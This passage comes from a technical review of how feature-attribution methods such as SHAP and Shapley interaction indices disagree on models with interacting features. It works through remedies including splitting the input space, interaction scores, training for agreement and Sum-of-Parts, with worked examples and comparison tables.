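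Cuts work less well on smooth interactions. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the interaction in their product x₁x₂ has a variance of 1/9. Cutting the range of x₁ into K equal strips lowers the interaction's average variance within a strip to 1/(9K²), so reducing it to 1% of its original size takes ten strips. Merging x₁ and x₂ removes it completely. For the switch, by contrast, one cut does what would otherwise require a group of three features.

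*GRANITE* acknowledges this limit and illustrates it with simulated data from a robot arm with eight joints. The algorithm returned eight regions, which leaves a reader with 64 curves to inspect. As a remedy, the paper splits the input space only to reduce interactions among three or more features and leaves pairwise interactions in place. This halved the number of regions to four, but in two of them the pure and full scores still differed strongly for at least one pair of joints.

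The framework also accepts groups of features. In a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, Herbinger and colleagues formed three groups by hand: demographics, body metrics (body-mass index and blood pressure) and laboratory markers. Over all patients, body metrics and laboratory markers were both far more important than demographics. Among patients with a low body-mass index, laboratory markers were by far the most important group, and body metrics were often the least important. Part of that change comes from the split itself, because patients on one side of a body-mass index threshold vary less in body-mass index. *GRANITE* leaves open how to choose the groups. An algorithm such as AGREED could choose them within each region, so that splitting the input space handles the switch-like interactions and merging features handles the smooth products.

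### Giving interactions their own scores

If there is no agreed way to divide a between-group interaction, a user can report it separately. With the groups A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4} of the four-feature example, an explanation could list 3 for A, 3 for B and 18 for their interaction. These add up to the output change of 24, and a reader can calculate the pure effects, Shapley values and full effects from them.

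With more groups, the number of possible interactions soon becomes unmanageable, so most methods report scores only up to a chosen order, usually pairs. The oldest of these, the Shapley interaction index, dates from 1999. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives its formula for a pair. It is a weighted average of

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over all sets S of the other features, with the same total weight for each size of S. In terms of the decomposition, the pair gets all of m({i, j}), half of each three-way term that contains it, a third of each four-way term and so on.

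Those fractions bring back the original problem one level higher. Terms beyond the chosen order have to go somewhere, and *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the indices differ mainly in where they put them. For f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₄ + 6x₂x₃ + 12x₁x₂x₃, with scores up to pairs, they give:

| Index | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | Sum |
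|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with the Shapley interaction index | 5 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| k-SII | −1 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 24 |

*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the history behind these rows. The 1999 index dropped the efficiency requirement, so its scores need not add up to the output. Later indices restored it in different ways. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps each feature's pure effect and divides the three-way term among the pairs. The k-SII index keeps the pair scores and corrects the single-feature scores. As a result, x₁ scores −1 on one of these two indices and 1 on the other, although adding x₁ never lowers this model's output.

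*TT-FSI* (2026) speeds up another index, Faithful Shapley, which chooses the scores that best predict v under a particular weighting. Here it gives the same numbers as k-SII, but for a product of four features it gives each pair 3/10 and each feature −1/5, whereas k-SII gives 1/3 and −1/4. All the efficient indices agree if the explanation includes every order, because each then returns the terms m(T).

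Reporting all the interactions is seldom practical. The bank's 16 features need 136 scores to cover single features and pairs. A photograph cut into 256 patches needs 32,896, and triples would add about 2.8 million. Exact calculation also requires evaluating v on every subset of features. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) did this only when there were at most 25 features.

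Recent methods avoid the full list by assuming that few interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) searches for the large ones with tools from error-correcting codes. It handles over 1,000 features, but it can fail if the model has many interactions of similar size, and it needs about 20,000 model evaluations for an input with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of evaluations roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They observed that a large interaction among several features usually comes with large interactions among subsets of them. Boosted trees learn such patterns easily, so the method fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions from the trees.

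One test used CLIP, a network that measures how well a caption fits a picture, with 60 to 85 image patches and words per input. About 200 terms described the outputs almost as well as the complete set of trees did. A linear model with one coefficient per patch or word stopped improving as Butler and colleagues gave it more masked inputs, which suggests that some patches and words interact.

But their terms are Fourier coefficients, which differ from m(T). For the product x₁x₂ with a baseline of zeros, the only non-zero m(T) is the pair's, which equals 1. The same product has four Fourier coefficients of size ¼: one for the constant, one for each feature and one for the pair. Formulas convert one list into the other, but two analysts who both report "the interaction" for this function could publish 1 and ¼.

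Thies and colleagues also fit trees to sampled values of v, then estimate a correction for what the trees missed. Their method had lower errors than earlier ones on tables, text, images and graphs. The correction helps with pairs but can make larger interactions less accurate, so they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Nobody can calculate the true interactions for CLIP, so they had to use faithfulness metrics instead. Their software offers up to ten indices, and the user has to choose among them.

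People also have to read the result. *SPEX* acknowledges that working through interactions by hand is slow. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) evaluated interactions by comparing them with passages that people had marked as relevant. They marked these passages as a flat set, so the comparison can't show whether anyone understands a statement about a combination.

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, still divide each interaction between features, but unequally. They move the features in small steps from their old values to their new ones, and give a larger share to the feature whose steps increase the interaction more. As the steps get smaller, the split approaches that of Integrated Gradients. On a dataset of German loan applicants, their method changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. A yes-or-no feature has no halfway value, so the method uses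 a weighted average of the model's outputs for yes and no. If both features in a pair are yes-or-no and the method averages over both, the interaction grows in proportion to each, so the split is equal.

### Training the model differently

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, made agreement part of the training objective. Besides the usual penalty for wrong predictions, their networks pay a penalty when two attribution methods disagree. One method is the slope of the output at the input, and the other is Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope along a path. The penalty depends on the correlation between the scores and between their rankings. (The printed formula adds the correlations to a loss that training minimises, which would reward disagreement, so the sign must be a misprint.)

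The researchers trained small networks on three tables with six or seven features each. On California house prices, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%, and from 56% to 79% for LIME and SmoothGrad, which were not part of the penalty. On a dataset of electricity prices, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The explanations did not become meaningless. When the researchers added columns of random numbers to the electricity data, LIME put one of them among its top five features for 9.1% of inputs, down from 11.8% with ordinary training.

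The penalty pushed the networks towards linearity, although the methods based on v can agree without it. For example, the function x₁² + 1.5x₂ is curved but additive, so it has no interactions. At the input (1, 1), its slopes are 2 and 1.5, but its average slopes between a baseline of zeros and that input are 1 and 1.5, so the slopes and the average slopes rank the features in opposite orders. Training to reduce this disagreement therefore removes curvature as well as interactions.

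Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. The networks again looked more linear, but agreement hardly improved, and the researchers concluded that linearity is not enough to produce agreement. Their evidence is weak because they measured linearity by the absolute error of the best linear fit, and halving all of a network's outputs halves that error without making the network any more linear. Their conclusion is still right, because slopes and Shapley values can rank features differently even in a linear model. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zeros, the slopes are 2 and 1 but the Shapley values are 2 and 3, since a slope measures a feature's effect per unit of change and a Shapley value measures the effect of its whole change from the baseline.

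*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023; published at ICML 2025) builds the explanation into the prediction. One trained component selects up to 20 groups of patches or words from each input, and each group contains about a fifth of the input. An existing network, left unchanged, makes a prediction from each group alone. Another trained component weights the groups, and the output is the weighted sum of the predictions.

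They justify the use of groups with a lower bound on the error of models that add up one contribution per feature. The smallest case of their theorem is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, with each feature either 0 or 1. Let α₁, α₂ and α₃ be the contributions. Adding feature 2 alone changes the output by 0, adding features 1 and 3 changes it by 0, and adding all three changes it by 2. The errors of the three predictions are

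|α₂|, |α₁ + α₃| and |2 − α₁ − α₂ − α₃|

The expressions inside the bars add up to 2, so the errors add up to at least 2 whatever the contributions are. You and colleagues calculated the bound for larger products and found that it grows exponentially with the number of features. The errors come from the products, which are interactions. You and colleagues blame correlated features, but the proof doesn't assume any distribution of the data.

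With the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the error is 0. Feature 2 is in both groups, which a partition does not allow. A partition would have to put all three features together to reach the same error, so overlapping groups can be smaller. In general, a sum of m products needs at most m such groups.

The accuracy results are less encouraging. The alternatives in the last column turn an attribution method into a predictor by giving the network only the highest-scoring fifth of the input.

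| Task | Measure | Original network | Sum-of-Parts | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet-S) | error rate | 0.097 | 0.267 | 0.306 |
| Maps of cosmic matter (CosmoGrid) | squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Questions about a text (MultiRC) | error rate | 0.318 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

Sum-of-Parts matches or beats every alternative, but its error on photographs and maps is almost three times that of the original network. This loss of accuracy may be acceptable in research. In the groups for the cosmic maps, large empty regions contributed more than dense clusters to estimates of the amount of matter in the universe, which fits earlier findings.

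The weighted sum also does not make the model groupwise additive, because both the groups and their weights depend on the whole input. Covering one patch can change all of them. The contributions always add up to the prediction, but removing a group need not change the prediction by that group's contribution. Occlusion and SHAP can still disagree on such a model.

### How the remedies compare with merging

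| Remedy | What stays fixed | Detail lost | Disagreement it reduces | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging features | model and baseline | effects of single features in a group | from interactions between groups | tables, photographs |
| Splitting the input space | model and features | one ranking for all inputs | from interactions or correlation | tables |
| Scoring interactions | model, features and baseline | the brevity of one score per feature | from interactions up to the chosen order | tables, text, images, graphs |
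| Training for agreement | features and baseline | some accuracy, curved effects | from interactions and curvature, in part | three small tables |
| Sum-of-Parts | the underlying network | accuracy, scores for single features | none directly; it supplies its own scores | photographs, cosmic maps, text |

An auditor assessing a bank's existing model can use only the first three remedies, because retraining would produce a different model. Splitting scores a married person relative to other married people, so the auditor cannot compare that score directly with a single person's. Merging keeps one baseline for everyone but might join marital status to age, so that neither has its own score. Interaction scores avoid both problems as long as there are few enough of them to read.

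With all of these remedies, the user still has to choose the baseline. Splitting is also harder to interpret for photographs, because a cut on the brightness of pixel 20,417 means nothing to a reader, unlike a cut such as "working day or not". *GRANITE* suggests splitting on recognisable concepts instead of pixels, but has tested the method only on tabular data.

### Keeping scores that disagree

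Laberge and colleagues accept that some users will prefer one explanation for the whole dataset, and advise them to show PDP, SHAP and PFI side by side so that differences between them reveal interactions. They also point to research that uses disagreement to find irregularities in models or data. In the bicycle data, for example, attributions with conflicting signs drew attention to records with a humidity of 0, a probable recording error that would have stayed hidden if a remedy had removed the conflict.

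Which score to use also depends on the question. A loan applicant who asks what would happen if one debt disappeared needs the full effect of that debt, while a regulator who asks whether postcode can change the prediction on its own needs the pure effect.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) turns this into a method. For each feature, it calculates the pure effect (the feature alone), the full effect (the feature in context) and the pure effect of all the remaining features. It uses these to label the feature as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated (switched off by another feature) or reversed.

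The third number is needed because two opposite situations can share the first two. In both, the features are uniform between 0 and 1 and count as high above 0.5. In the first situation, the model returns 1 if either feature is high, and both features are high. In the second, the model returns 1 only if both features are high, and only x₁ is high.

| Model | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Interaction |
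|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough, both high | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Both are needed, only x₁ high | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

In both models, x₁ has a pure effect of 0.25, a full effect of 0 and therefore a Shapley value of 0.125. In the first, x₁ is redundant because x₂ already provides the same effect. In the second, a low x₂ switches off the effect of x₁. The effect of x₂ alone distinguishes the models, since it is 0.25 in the first and −0.25 in the second. A negative interaction is therefore not always a sign of redundancy, although *TN-SHAP-G* describes it as one.

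In random forests trained on four real tabular datasets, 45% to 57% of the pairs of scores with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. Oh counted only clear cases, about a quarter of all labels, so the share among all features could differ. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect by itself, and its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. A single score for smoking would have combined the two effects.

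The labels depend on the threshold below which the user ignores an effect. For models trained on simulated data, the labels matched those for the true function 95% of the time when the threshold was a tenth of the output's standard deviation, but only 60% to 70% of the time when it was a hundredth. Anyone who publishes the labels should therefore also publish the threshold and the three effects the labels are based on.
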